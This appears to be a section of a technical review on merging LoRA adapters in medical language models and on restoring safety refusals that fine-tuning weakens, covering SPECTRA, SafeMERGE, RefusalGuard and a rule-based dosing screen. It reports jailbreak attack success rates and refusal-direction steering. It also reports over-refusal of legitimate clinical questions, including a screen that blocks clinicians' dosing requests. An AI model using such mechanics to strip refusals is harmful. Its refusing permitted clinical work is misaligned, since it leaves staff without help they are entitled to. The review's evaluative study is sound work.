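Suppose each matrix is a single number, with $B_1 = 2$, $A_1 = 3$, $B_2 = 1$ and $A_2 = 4$. The first adapter's update is 6 and the second's is 4. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the merged update is $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 4 = 4.6$.

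A developer might instead average the $B$s and the $A$s first and then multiply. That gives $B = 0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1.3$ and $A = 0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 4 = 3.7$, and their product is 4.81. The two results look close, but they consist of different things:

$$4.81 = \underbrace{0.09 \times 6}_{\text{first adapter}} + \underbrace{0.49 \times 4}_{\text{second adapter}} + \underbrace{0.21 \times (2 \times 4 + 1 \times 3)}_{\text{cross terms}}$$

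Averaging the factors squares the weights, so the first adapter's weight is 0.09 instead of 0.3 and the second's is 0.49 instead of 0.7. The cross terms contribute 2.31, nearly half of the total. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives the same expansion for full matrices and notes that the cross terms are not updates for either task. In a real merge, a cross term pairs features that the medical adapter's $A$ learned to detect with changes that the instruction adapter's $B$ learned to make, a combination that neither training run tested.

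The practical effect of this is less certain. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that merging the factors separately typically lowered average performance by more than 10% compared with merging the products. In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) describe the interference as typically minor for their own variant of LoRA, but they also found that adding the updates works better.

The difference is easy to miss because common software offers both methods. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes two such options in a widely used adapter library. "Linear" combines the $A$s and $B$s separately, while "cat" stacks the matrices side by side and gives the exact weighted sum of the updates. The stacked adapter is larger, since two adapters of rank 8 become one of rank 16. Two developers who both report merging with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 may have built different models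 if they used different options.

### A merged model that started reasoning aloud

Zou (2026), in *When Domain Pretraining Interferes with Instruction Alignment*, trained two LoRA adapters for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. One adapter learned from medical text by predicting the next token, and the other, the instruction adapter, learned from medical questions and answers. Zou then added the two adapters' weight updates together, scaling the medical-text updates by 0.3 and the instruction updates by 0.7, and saved the result as a single model.

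The main test used BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one to four words a model's answers share with reference answers. The model scored 17.84 with the instruction adapter alone, and the merged model scored 6.50. But accuracy on MedQA rose from 0.664 to 0.681, and average accuracy across the multiple-choice tests barely differed, at 0.777 and 0.778.

The merged model had begun to write out its reasoning, even though Zou used a prompt template meant to prevent this. Qwen3 models can produce a passage of reasoning between special markers before they answer, but training on short, direct answers had suppressed this before the merge. BLEU penalises the reasoning heavily because the reference answers contain nothing like it. If 40 words of a 100-word answer match the reference, adding 200 words of unmatched reasoning cuts the matching share from 40% to 13%.

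So the fall in BLEU shows that the merged model no longer reliably did what its instruction adapter had taught it, but it doesn't show that the medical advice got worse. Such lapses could be a serious problem for a hospital whose software expects a brief answer, or whose deferral messages have to reach a clinician in a fixed format. Scoring the answers again with the reasoning deleted would show how much of the drop comes from the extra text.

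The MedQA gain is weak evidence that merging added medical knowledge. The gain of 1.7 percentage points is about 22 questions on the usual 1,273-question test, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The average over all the exams hardly changed, so the merged model probably scored slightly lower on some of the others.

#### Two changes at once

Zou attributes the return of the reasoning to the medical-text adapter. But merging also reduced the instruction adapter to 70% of its strength, which might be enough on its own to bring the reasoning back. Testing a model with the instruction adapter at 0.7 and no medical adapter would distinguish between the two explanations.

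Reasoning can also leak into replies without any merging. A later version of the paper counted signs of leaked reasoning, such as special markers and numbered steps, in eight models. Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of Zou's base model, showed them in at least 98% of replies with a plain template and 1% or 2% with one called "soft". With a "strict" template, the rate was between 64% and 72%, and every reply broke the required format. Some of the apparent damage from merging may therefore be Qwen3's ordinary sensitivity to prompt layout.

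*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that studies of merged adapters often omit comparisons with single adapters. Without these comparisons, a reader can't tell whether the merge caused the damage or one of the adapters was already poor. The paper tested each adapter individually and found that two standard merging methods retained earlier skills nearly as well as the single-adapter scores implied was possible.

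Merging whole models has also preserved instruction-following much better than Zou's merge did. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) merged a version of Llama 3.1 trained on clinical text with Meta's general instruction-tuned version, without using adapters. On IFEval, which tests whether replies obey explicit instructions, the clinical model scored 0.224, the general model 0.525, and a merge with a 0.7 setting for the general model 0.517. The merged model's average medical score was 0.697, slightly higher than the clinical model's 0.690 and the general model's 0.685.

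The two original models were only half a point apart on medical tests, so the merge had little clinical advantage to lose. Lyu and colleagues also selected good mixtures from a range using the same tests they report, so the best scores are somewhat inflated. Still, their result suggests that merging doesn't have to cause a sharp loss of trained behaviour.

### Pipeline mistakes and earlier results

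Zou's paper has gone through three versions, and the merged model looks less successful in the second than it apparently did in the first. One paragraph in the second version describes the merged model as stable across decoding settings and discusses temperatures of 0.2 and 0.95. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) But the accompanying table covers only temperatures of 0 and 0.6, and all its BLEU-4 scores are between 5.99 and 6.58. The paragraph is probably left over from the first version, which would mean Zou originally considered the merged model robust.

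The second version also warns that small mistakes can make a merged model appear to behave like the instruction adapter alone. A developer might load the wrong adapter, save one model over another in the same folder, or use a different prompt template in testing. Zou may not have made any of these mistakes, but they could explain why a merged model would first look sound and later score 6.50.

To catch such errors, Zou provides a routine that compares the saved weights with the intended sum. In the one-number example, the difference between the merged weight and the base weight should be 4.6. A difference of 4 would mean the file contains only the second adapter at full strength, and 4.81 would mean the software had averaged the factors. The check can't detect a wrong template, because the template isn't part of the weights.

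A model can behave differently after an adapter is folded into its weights, even if the addition is correct, because saving the weights can round them. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. If a weight is 1.000 and the adapter adds 0.002, the saved weight rounds back to 1.000 and the update is lost. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 trained models with their LoRA adapters separate and folded in. Under criteria set in advance, a folded model passed only if it gave the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and its main results changed by no more than two percentage points. Only three of the 51 passed. Most changes in the main results were small, but folding noticeably weakened the effect of one training method whose updates were small and spread out.

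A hospital should therefore run its refusal and deferral tests on the exact file it plans to use, even if the model passed them with the adapter still separate.

### Whether the two updates conflict

In the third version of the paper, Zou looks for a cause by comparing the directions of the two adapters' updates. For each layer, Zou treated the two updates as vectors and calculated the cosine between them. The cosines were generally small and rose towards the later layers. Zou describes the directions as partially misaligned and suggests that a merging method that accounts for this could reduce interference.

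A small cosine is ambiguous evidence of conflict, however. A strongly negative cosine would mean that the updates push the same weights in opposite directions, but one near zero means only that they are close to perpendicular, which is normal for two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues make their adapters nearly perpendicular to reduce interference, by giving each one a fixed random $A$ and training only $B$. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) cites earlier work in which highly aligned adapters merged poorly. By that reasoning, Zou's adapters should have been fairly good candidates for merging. Perpendicular updates can still interfere in a way the cosines don't measure, because later layers respond to the combined change in the activations.

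The sizes of the updates may be more informative. Zou found that the medical-text updates were consistently larger than the instruction updates. If a medical-text update were twice as large as the instruction update, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would give them relative contributions of 0.6 and 0.7. The merge would then be nearly even, although the instruction adapter has more than twice the weight.

Zou also tried a small repair. For each layer, the method computes a conflict direction from the difference between the two updates, removes some of that direction from the instruction update, and then merges as before. In a limited test, this could improve accuracy or reduce the unwanted reasoning more than removing a random direction did. But if the conflict direction is just the difference, the repaired merge is still a weighted sum of the same two updates. The method would then only choose new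 weights for each layer, and searching for weights directly might work as well.

### More refusals in the merged model

Zou reports one possible safety benefit of merging. On a small set of probe questions, the merged model refused more often than the model with only the instruction adapter. When asked how to make poison, the merged model identified the request as malicious in its written reasoning and then firmly refused.

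Nobody trained either adapter specifically to refuse, so the behaviour may have come from the base model. Qwen3's developers had already trained it to decline harmful requests, and reducing the instruction adapter to 70% could have restored some of that behaviour, along with the reasoning. The reasoning might also help the model recognise bad intent. Zou presents the link as a correlation, and the probe set is too small to measure the size of the effect, let alone establish which explanation is right. A useful experiment would be to stop the merged model from writing its reasoning and see whether it still refuses.

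The probe result also doesn't show whether the merged model over-refuses, for example by declining to tell a toxicologist how a poison damages the liver.

Developers can include a dedicated safety adapter in a merge. Zhang and colleagues did this on Llama-3-8B with adapters for language, maths, code and safety. Used alone, an ordinary LoRA safety adapter refused 91.6% of a set of harmful requests. Their variant merged better overall than ordinary LoRA, but they caution that adding a safety adapter to a finished model may not be enough where safety requirements are strict. In those cases they recommend training an adapter on safety first and then on the new task. One safety-trained adapter can be the starting point for every task, but a hospital that later changed its refusal rules would have to repeat both the safety training and the task training.

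### Carrying refusals to another model

Weight merging requires adapters that fit the same base model. In *Command-V*, Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) transferred a trained refusal adapter's effect to a model of a different size. They used DiReFT, a kind of adapter that edits a model's activations directly, and trained it on 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that use tricks such as fictional settings to get around safety training. The training set also included harmless requests that look like such attacks.

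Wang and colleagues worked with two general Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. To use the small model's adapter in the large one, they converted the large model's activations into the small model's format, used the adapter to calculate a change, and converted that change back. They fit the conversion matrices by running the same ordinary prompts through both models. The large model needs no additional training.

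Each model was tested on 2,000 harmful prompts and 221 harmless ones. A separate safety model judged the replies to the harmful prompts, and people read the replies to the harmless ones.

| | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, no adapter | 36.85% | 1.36% |
| 8B model, own adapter | 28.55% | 2.26% |
| 8B model, adapter from 3B | 20.40% | 4.52% |
| 3B model, no adapter | 31.30% | 3.17% |
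| 3B model, own adapter | 12.20% | 8.60% |
| 3B model, adapter from 8B | 16.4% | 14.48% |

The transferred adapter protected the 8B model better than the final version of the adapter trained on that model. An earlier checkpoint of the 8B model's own adapter had reached 21.05%, almost as good as the transferred adapter. On the 3B model, the transferred adapter was worse than the model's own adapter on both measures.

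Both transfers increased over-refusal, raising the number of harmless prompts refused from 3 to 10 on the 8B model and from 7 to 32 on the 3B model. These prompts were designed to resemble attacks, so most ordinary clinical questions would probably be refused less often. However, some legitimate clinical questions, such as an emergency nurse asking about a lethal dose of paracetamol, may be closer to these prompts.

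## SPECTRA: restoring refusals that medical fine-tuning weakened

A medical model can lose refusals that its base model had, even if its training data contain nothing harmful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair called SPECTRA, which calculates a small change to the medical model's weights without retraining it. On two medical models, SPECTRA cut harmful answers to medical requests by more than half and left medical exam scores unchanged. It does not train an adapter, but its update has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

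### Refusals lost through harmless training

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that training a safe model on ordinary instructions makes it comply with more harmful requests. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training general models with LoRA for one pass through harmless data from several fields. They compared average refusal rates on seven sets of harmful prompts before and after training. Medical data lowered the rate from 80.3% to 56.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 78.1% to 62.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. One likely reason is that none of the training examples contains a refusal.

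The size of the loss is hard to predict. Training on maths data lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 points, while training on programming data lowered them by 64.5 points in one model and 0.3 in another. A single test can also be misleading. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of one set of harmful requests but only 22.1% of another.

Larger models aren't necessarily better protected against the effects of medical fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 6.40 to 4.85 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

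### Medical models controlling a robot

The broadest comparison of medical models with their base models is Nakao and Takemoto's *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). They put 72 language models in charge of a robot in a simulated hospital room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. A model could reply with a command for the robot or refuse. GPT-5.4 judged that the models' responses broke the AMA's principles of medical ethics for 54.4% of the instructions on average. The models refused orders to steal supplies or wreck equipment more readily than orders to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings, which sound more like ordinary clinical commands.

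Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general ones. Seven of these broke the principles less often than their general counterparts. The average difference favoured the medical models by 3.4 percentage points but wasn't statistically significant. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe did worse than their base models, while UltraMedical did better. MedGemma did worse than Gemma 3 in the 4-billion-weight version and better in the 27-billion-weight version. The comparison doesn't separate models trained with adapters from those trained in full.

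Li and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of UltraMedical gave unsafe replies to 61.2% of the MedHarm requests, compared with 1.6% for the Llama model it came from. Another medical version of the same Llama gave unsafe replies to only 4.8%. The UltraMedical result conflicts with the view of Nakao and Takemoto, who take UltraMedical as a sign that medical training can preserve safety.

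The base model's behaviour in each test probably explains the conflict. As robot controllers, all the Llama models broke the principles on more than 60% of instructions, so medical training had few refusals left to remove. In conversation, Llama refused nearly every harmful request, so training could remove many more refusals. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that asking for replies in a fixed command format may weaken refusals. A hospital should therefore compare a medical model with its base model in the format it plans to use.

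Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, but average violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. They also had a harmless version of every instruction, and the reminder raised the small MedGemma's refusals of these from 7.0% to 96.3%.

### Finding the refusal direction

SPECTRA builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. When a residual-stream activation has a large enough component along this direction, the model tends to refuse.

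To find the direction, Chhabra and colleagues used 160 harmful requests from public test sets and 160 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general collection. They ran 128 of each through the base model, recorded the vectors at one layer and one token position, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The subtraction cancels what the two groups share, such as the grammar of a request, and leaves the differences between them. It gives a different candidate for each layer and position. The researchers used the remaining 32 prompts of each kind to find the candidate that most strongly controlled refusal. For example, adding it to the vectors of a harmless prompt should make the model refuse. They excluded candidates that disturbed replies to harmless prompts too much, and any from the last fifth of the layers.

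### The change to the weights

Next, Chhabra and colleagues ran another set of harmful prompts through the medical model and recorded the outputs of the weight matrix $W$ that they planned to change. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these outputs were strongest. The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and discards the rest.

SPECTRA replaces $W$ with

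$$W' = W + a\, r r^{\top} P W$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the change. For an input $x$, the old output is $h = Wx$, and the new one is

$$h' = h + a\,(r^{\top} P h)\, r$$

The expression in brackets is a single number that measures how far the output points along $r$ after $P$ has discarded part of it. The model then gets an extra push towards refusal in proportion to that number. The number should be large for a harmful request and near zero for a harmless one, so the model doesn't need a separate classifier to decide when to apply the push.

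In a small example, the outputs have two entries, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, $a = 0.5$, and $P$ keeps only the first entry. A harmful request gives $h = (10, 1)$, which $P$ changes to $(10, 0)$. The dot product with $r$ is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, so the update adds $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ times $r$. A harmless request gives $h = (0.5, 5)$, which $P$ changes to $(0.5, 0)$. The dot product is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so the update adds only 0.15 times $r$. Without $P$, the dot product for the harmless request would be $0.3 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.3$, and the update would add 2.15 times $r$, about 72% of what it adds for the harmful request with $P$.

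SPECTRA's update amplifies an existing signal. If that signal is zero for a harmful request, the update adds nothing, and if it is negative, the update pushes the model away from refusing.

The change also has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update, with the column $a\,r$ as $B$ and the row $r^{\top} P W$ as $A$. In Llama 2, SPECTRA changes two matrices in one layer, and the changes can be stored as about 23,000 numbers, compared with 2.1 million in the MedSafetyBench adapters. Chhabra and colleagues write the change directly into the weights, but a hospital could store these numbers separately and remove the repair as easily as it unloads an adapter.

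#### How selective the push is

$P$ is less selective in practice than in the example. For the medical Llama 2, it keeps 2,096 of 4,096 directions, so it would keep about half of a random vector's squared length. The selectivity must come mostly from how outputs align with $r$ within those directions.

Chhabra and colleagues checked this with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The push along the base model's direction was much stronger for harmful prompts at the last token of the prompt, but four tokens earlier it was nearly as strong for harmless prompts as for harmful ones.

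A refusal direction calculated from the medical model itself worked less well. In a trial without $P$, adding the base model's direction cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, while the medical model's own direction cut it only to 25%. The push along the medical model's own direction was also much less selective at the last token.

Medical training weakened the refusal signal but did not erase it. On harmful prompts, the output of the layer that SPECTRA modifies was about a quarter smaller along the refusal direction in the medical Llama 2 than in the base model. Almost none of this loss came from that layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have passed on a weaker signal. SPECTRA amplifies the signal at this one layer and does not repair the earlier ones.

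### Results on two medical models

Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on medical versions of Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. The first two rows below show how often each model failed to refuse.

| | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Gemma 2, before | Gemma 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical requests | 28.8% | 11.6% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Harmful general requests | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
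| Success of three automated attacks | 9–31% | 0–6% | 36–69% | 0–7% |
| PubMedQA accuracy | 77.5% | 77.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| MedMCQA accuracy | 41.7% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

The medical requests come from MedSafetyBench, and the percentages are consistent with its 900 test requests. If all 900 were used, harmful answers fell from 259 to 104 for Llama 2 and from 180 to 49 for Gemma 2. These are large improvements for a method that uses no medical safety examples, but Llama 2 still complies with about one in nine harmful medical requests, so it is not ready for use with patients.

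"Restoring" is a fair description for Llama 2, because the original chat model refused nearly all the MedSafetyBench requests that GPT-4 wrote. The word is less well supported for Gemma 2, because its base model has no similar score. Before the repair, both medical models still refused nearly all the general requests, so a developer who tested only general requests would have seen no problem.

The repair had mixed results in other fields. On a finance version of Llama 2, the rate of harmful answers to finance requests fell only from 8.5% to 7.0%. On a finance version of Gemma 2, it fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, but the model's score on a general reading test dropped by five points.

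Identical scores on the two medical exams are good evidence that SPECTRA did little harm to exam knowledge. The evidence on other abilities is less precise. The medical models' scores on five general tests changed by at most two points, but every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests samples of about 200 questions, so few that a small loss could easily go unnoticed. On a test of long conversations, some scores rose and others fell, but they were too low to begin with to support a conclusion. The medical Llama 2's score for revising a text reliably fell from 9.8% to zero, while its score for following earlier instructions rose from 17.4% to 20.6%.

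### False refusals and other limits

SPECTRA hardly changed how often the models refused 1,000 harmless instructions. False refusals rose by 0.2 percentage points in the medical Llama 2 and 0.3 in the medical Gemma 2, which is two and three extra refusals, respectively. ROSI, a related method that also edits the weights, raised them by 8.1 and 5.7 points. Another method raised them by 98.5 points on Llama 2, so the model refused almost everything. A weaker setting would probably have avoided that, and the researchers had tuned SPECTRA's own settings, so the comparison may favor SPECTRA.

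The 1,000 instructions came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless prompts for calculating $r$. SPECTRA uses a direction chosen to separate Alpaca's instructions from harmful requests, so these instructions are about the easiest possible test of over-refusal. Few of them resemble what hospital staff would ask.

Safe medical questions with alarming words, like those in *CLINIC*, would be a much better test. An emergency nurse's question about a paracetamol overdose could easily fall between the two groups. If the output for that question in the worked example were $(7, 3)$, the number would be 4.2, and the question would get 70% of the push that the harmful request got. Whether the model then refused would depend on how close it already was to refusing.

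Each model also needed its own settings. For the medical Llama 2, Chhabra and colleagues set $a$ to 0.07 in the attention matrix and 0.05 in the feed-forward matrix. For Gemma 2, they used 0.01 in attention and zero in the feed-forward part. A hospital would have to repeat this tuning for its own model, using both harmful requests and ordinary clinical questions. If it tuned only on harmful requests, the strongest setting would tend to look best, and the hospital would miss over-refusal. It should set aside other examples of both kinds for the final test.

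Like the MedSafetyBench adapters, SPECTRA can't teach deferral. Its direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a question about a warfarin dose is harmless. A developer could try to calculate a deferral direction from cases where a model defers and cases where it answers. But that would require a base model that already defers in the right cases, and the exam experiments with missing facts suggest such models are hard to find.

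### SafeMERGE: repair with a second adapter

A hospital that trained its medical model with LoRA can repair the model's safety with another LoRA adapter. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on medical questions from PubMedQA and a second on up to 2,500 public examples of harmful requests with safe replies. They then merged the two only in the layers where the medical adapter seemed to have damaged safety.

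To find those layers, they subtracted the weights of the original pretrained model from those of its safety-trained version. The difference shows roughly how safety training changed each layer, though it also includes the other effects of instruction tuning. They projected the medical adapter's update onto this difference and calculated the cosine between the update and its projection. If the cosine fell below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they replaced the update with a weighted average of the medical and safety updates.

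On Llama-3.1-8B, medical training raised the share of harmful answers on a general test from 11.3% to 23.5%, and the selective merge lowered it to 9.1%. PubMedQA accuracy was 78.8% before the merge and 79.0% after. Instruction-following and general-knowledge scores barely changed, so this merge avoided the breakdown in trained behaviour that Zou saw.

Djuhera and colleagues didn't measure false refusals in their main tests of SafeMERGE. When Chhabra and colleagues applied it to their own medical models, false refusals rose by 14.4 points on Llama 2 and 11.2 on Gemma 2.

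### RefusalGuard: protecting refusals during training

Another approach is to prevent the loss while the model learns medicine. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, used ReFT, the family of activation-editing adapters that includes DiReFT. Before training, they found several refusal directions in the base model at each layer they planned to edit. During training, they penalised any edit that moved a vector along those directions:

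$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|Q(\tilde h - h)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $\tilde h$ is the edited one, and $Q$ keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. The adapter can still change the vector freely in all other directions. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary ReFT training.

Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless MedQA questions and then gave it three general sets of harmful prompts.

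| | MedQA accuracy | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 79.2% | 33–38% | 62–67% |
| RefusalGuard | 77.5% | 4–5% | 95–96% |

SPECTRA lowered the model's MedQA score by 1.7 points. That is a small loss if the hospital needs the refusals, but the model might now also refuse a prompt such as "define a lethal dose of morphine". The results don't cover harmful medical requests or harmless questions that sound dangerous.

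The table also compares two kinds of adapter, so it can't show by itself that the penalty made the difference. A separate experiment on the same Llama model is more informative because it used ReFT throughout. Without the penalty, 41% of harmful prompts succeeded and the score on useful tasks was 78.1%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, these figures were 12% and 77.2%. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowered both further, to 7% and 74.9%.

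The penalty reduces the damage but does not prevent all of it. An edit that avoids the refusal directions at one layer can still change what later layers write along them. In the same model, a measure of how closely harmful prompts lined up with the original refusal directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63 after ordinary ReFT training, but only to 0.84 with RefusalGuard.

Both SPECTRA and the method of Asif and Amiri assume that refusal depends on a few directions that researchers can identify and treat separately from medical skill. Seth and colleagues note that this assumption is disputed, because other researchers have found that the changes that affect a model's safety can't be cleanly separated from those that affect its skill.

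### Choosing between protection, repair and a refusal adapter

Protection during training suits a developer who still has the training data and is willing to retrain the model. The simplest method is to mix refusals into the medical examples, which Djuhera and colleagues also tried. On Llama-3.1-8B, it kept harmful answers at 11.8%, close to the original 11.3%. On Llama 2, it hardly helped. Harmful answers rose from 5.0% before medical training to 12.2% with refusals mixed in, compared with 12.5% for medical data alone. RefusalGuard is harder to set up, but its results on Llama-3.1-8B make it worth trying where mixing in refusals isn't enough.

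Repairing a medical model's refusals suits a hospital that has downloaded the finished model and can't repeat its training. SPECTRA requires the weights of both the medical model and its base model, so a hospital that can access the model only through a company's interface can't use it. The base model must also be good at refusing.

A simple repair takes seconds and a protected training run takes hours, but protection may recover more refusals after a serious loss. In Seth and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B on legal text lowered its average refusal rate from 80.3% to 51.9%. The simple repair raised it to 72.8%, and the protected run reached 93.6%. After maths training, which had done little damage, the simple repair did slightly better, at 96.7% against 93.7%. Several of these rates are well above the original model's, and the average includes only harmful prompts, so some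 of the gain could come with over-refusal.

A refusal adapter is the better choice if the base model never learned to refuse. Medalpaca's base model, for example, has no reliable refusals for SPECTRA to transfer. An adapter can also teach refusals that follow a hospital's own rules, such as referring nurses to the incident form when they want to alter a chart. Of these approaches, only training an adapter could teach deferral directly. To teach either refusal or deferral, the developer has to write the examples, including ordinary questions with answers.

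Further medical training could weaken the refusals again, whichever method a hospital uses. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests on harmful requests and ordinary clinical questions after every update, even when the new data look harmless.

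## Aletheia: enforcing refusals in software outside the model

Further training can weaken a model's refusals, but it has no effect on a refusal that ordinary software makes before the model runs. In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) use this design in a diagnostic aid for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. They trained a LoRA adapter to improve the model's diagnoses and used word-matching rules for refusals. The rules made no mistakes on 21 test inputs, but that is too few to tell how often they would fail in a clinic.

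### A diagnostic aid on a laptop

Aletheia is meant for district hospitals and health centres where one clinician may see 80 to 120 patients a day, often without reliable internet. The clinician enters symptoms and gets follow-up questions, then suggested tests. After the clinician enters the results, the model offers a likely diagnosis and treatment options.

The base model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model with 3 billion weights. The adapter has rank 32, changes all the attention and feed-forward matrices, and adds about 60 million weights, or 2% of the model. Its 27,000 training examples cover 50 conditions common in East Africa, and 60% of the examples are synthetic cases built from handwritten templates. Walusimbi and colleagues merged the adapter into the base model and compressed the result to 1.93 gigabytes, about five bits per weight, so it runs on a laptop with 8 gigabytes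 of memory.

The compressed model ranked the right diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases and among its top three in all ten. The test cases came from the same templates as most of the training data, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the model would diagnose real patients.

The synthetic cases train the model on eight kinds of task, none of which is refusal. One of the eight is immediate treatment, and training on it might even make the model more likely to recommend a drug and a dose.

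### Two signals for each refusal

The software checks the clinician's text before it builds a prompt or starts the model. It refuses five classes of request:

- doses for children, or doses that depend on weight
- doses of controlled drugs or sedatives
- doses of other drugs
- prescriptions
- lethal doses

Most of these questions are appropriate for a clinician to ask. Walusimbi and colleagues block them because a wrong dose is the most harmful output the system could produce, and a small model will usually answer. Except for those about lethal doses, these refusals are closer to deferral, since they leave the decision with the clinician.

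Each class needs two signals in the text: a request marker and a hazard marker. With $R_k(x)$ true if text $x$ contains a request marker for class $k$, and $H_k(x)$ true if it contains a hazard marker, the rule is

$$\text{refuse}(x) = \bigvee_{k=1}^{5} \big(R_k(x) \wedge H_k(x)\big)$$

The software refuses if a question contains both markers for at least one class. The question "what dose of gentamicin for a 3 kg neonate" contains both because it asks for a dose and mentions a newborn's weight. Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing.

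Blocking every message that contains a hazard marker would also block ordinary case histories. Walusimbi and colleagues give the example "gave 500 mg ceftriaxone at 0600, creatinine now 180", which contains a drug and an amount but no request. Blood creatinine is a measure of kidney function, so a system that rejected this note would lose facts it needs for the diagnosis.

The second signal doesn't prevent every false refusal. "Mother can't say what dose of paracetamol she gave" could contain both signals, even though it only reports the patient's history. Requiring both signals also means that the rule misses a real request if it fails to recognise either one. If the word lists recognised 90% of the ways to ask and 90% of the ways to mention a hazard, and the misses were independent, the rule would catch only 81% of requests.

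### The 21 probes

Walusimbi and colleagues tested the screen on 21 inputs held out during development. It refused nine and passed twelve, all correctly.

The nine refusals cover five classes, an average of fewer than two per class. A screen that missed 28% of dosing requests would have about a 5% chance of catching nine out of nine, because $0.72^9 \approx 0.05$. A screen that wrongly refused 22% of harmless notes would have about the same chance of passing all twelve. To be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1%, the developers would need to test about 300 dosing requests with no misses.

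Even 300 probes would be convincing only if they resembled what clinicians type. The paper doesn't describe who wrote the 21 or how varied they were. Two of its authors founded the company that plans to sell Aletheia, which is another reason to want an outside test.

### The argument for code

Walusimbi and colleagues argue that software around the model should enforce any safety property that must hold. A coded refusal is deterministic, so the same text always gets the same result. Developers can test it, auditors can read it, and it stays the same if someone retrains or replaces the model. Walusimbi and colleagues say a refusal that depends on the model following an instruction has none of these properties.

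They compared the screen with a prompt, and didn't measure how often their model would answer a dosing question without the screen. But trained refusals can vary too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four general models 876 harmful prompts at 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the result changed at least once between a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still changed, partly because the model judging the replies was inconsistent.

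The variation depended heavily on the subject. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm counted as unstable. A well-trained model may therefore respond quite consistently to questions about lethal doses, but a question about a newborn's antibiotic dose is harder because it is legitimate.

A bigger advantage for Aletheia is that the screen works independently of the model. It checks only the clinician's text, so it was unaffected when the developers merged and compressed their adapter. Earlier tests on other models showed that merging alone can change trained behaviour, so if the refusals were in the adapter, the developers would have to test them again after each of these steps. The screen also runs before the software looks up saved assessments of similar cases, so a request can't bypass it by matching one.

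*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by sending commands to other software. In one customer-service test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. But a company that can't tolerate a single leak of its patient database needs to rule some actions out completely. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 34 of 57 requirements for an assistant that works with medical records. A language model wrote those requirements, so the share might be different for a real hospital's list.

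Many of their rules check a command before it runs, for example whether the person trying to cancel a ticket owns it. Code can check this exactly because the ticket's owner is a field in a database. Aletheia's rules have to recognise requests in free text, so they can miss some even though the software always applies them. A wording that gets past the rules once will do so every time.

### What word rules miss

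Ordinary people phrase dosing questions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. They wrote a simple checker that used text patterns to find the drug, dose and timing, then applied the limits on the product label. The checker could process only 38 of the questions and got 13 of those right.

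Aletheia's task is easier because it only has to detect requests for a dose. Clinicians may also use more standard terms than Reddit users, though they abbreviate a lot. In the same experiment, the eight language models tested approved between 14% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibit, which supports keeping models from answering dosing questions.

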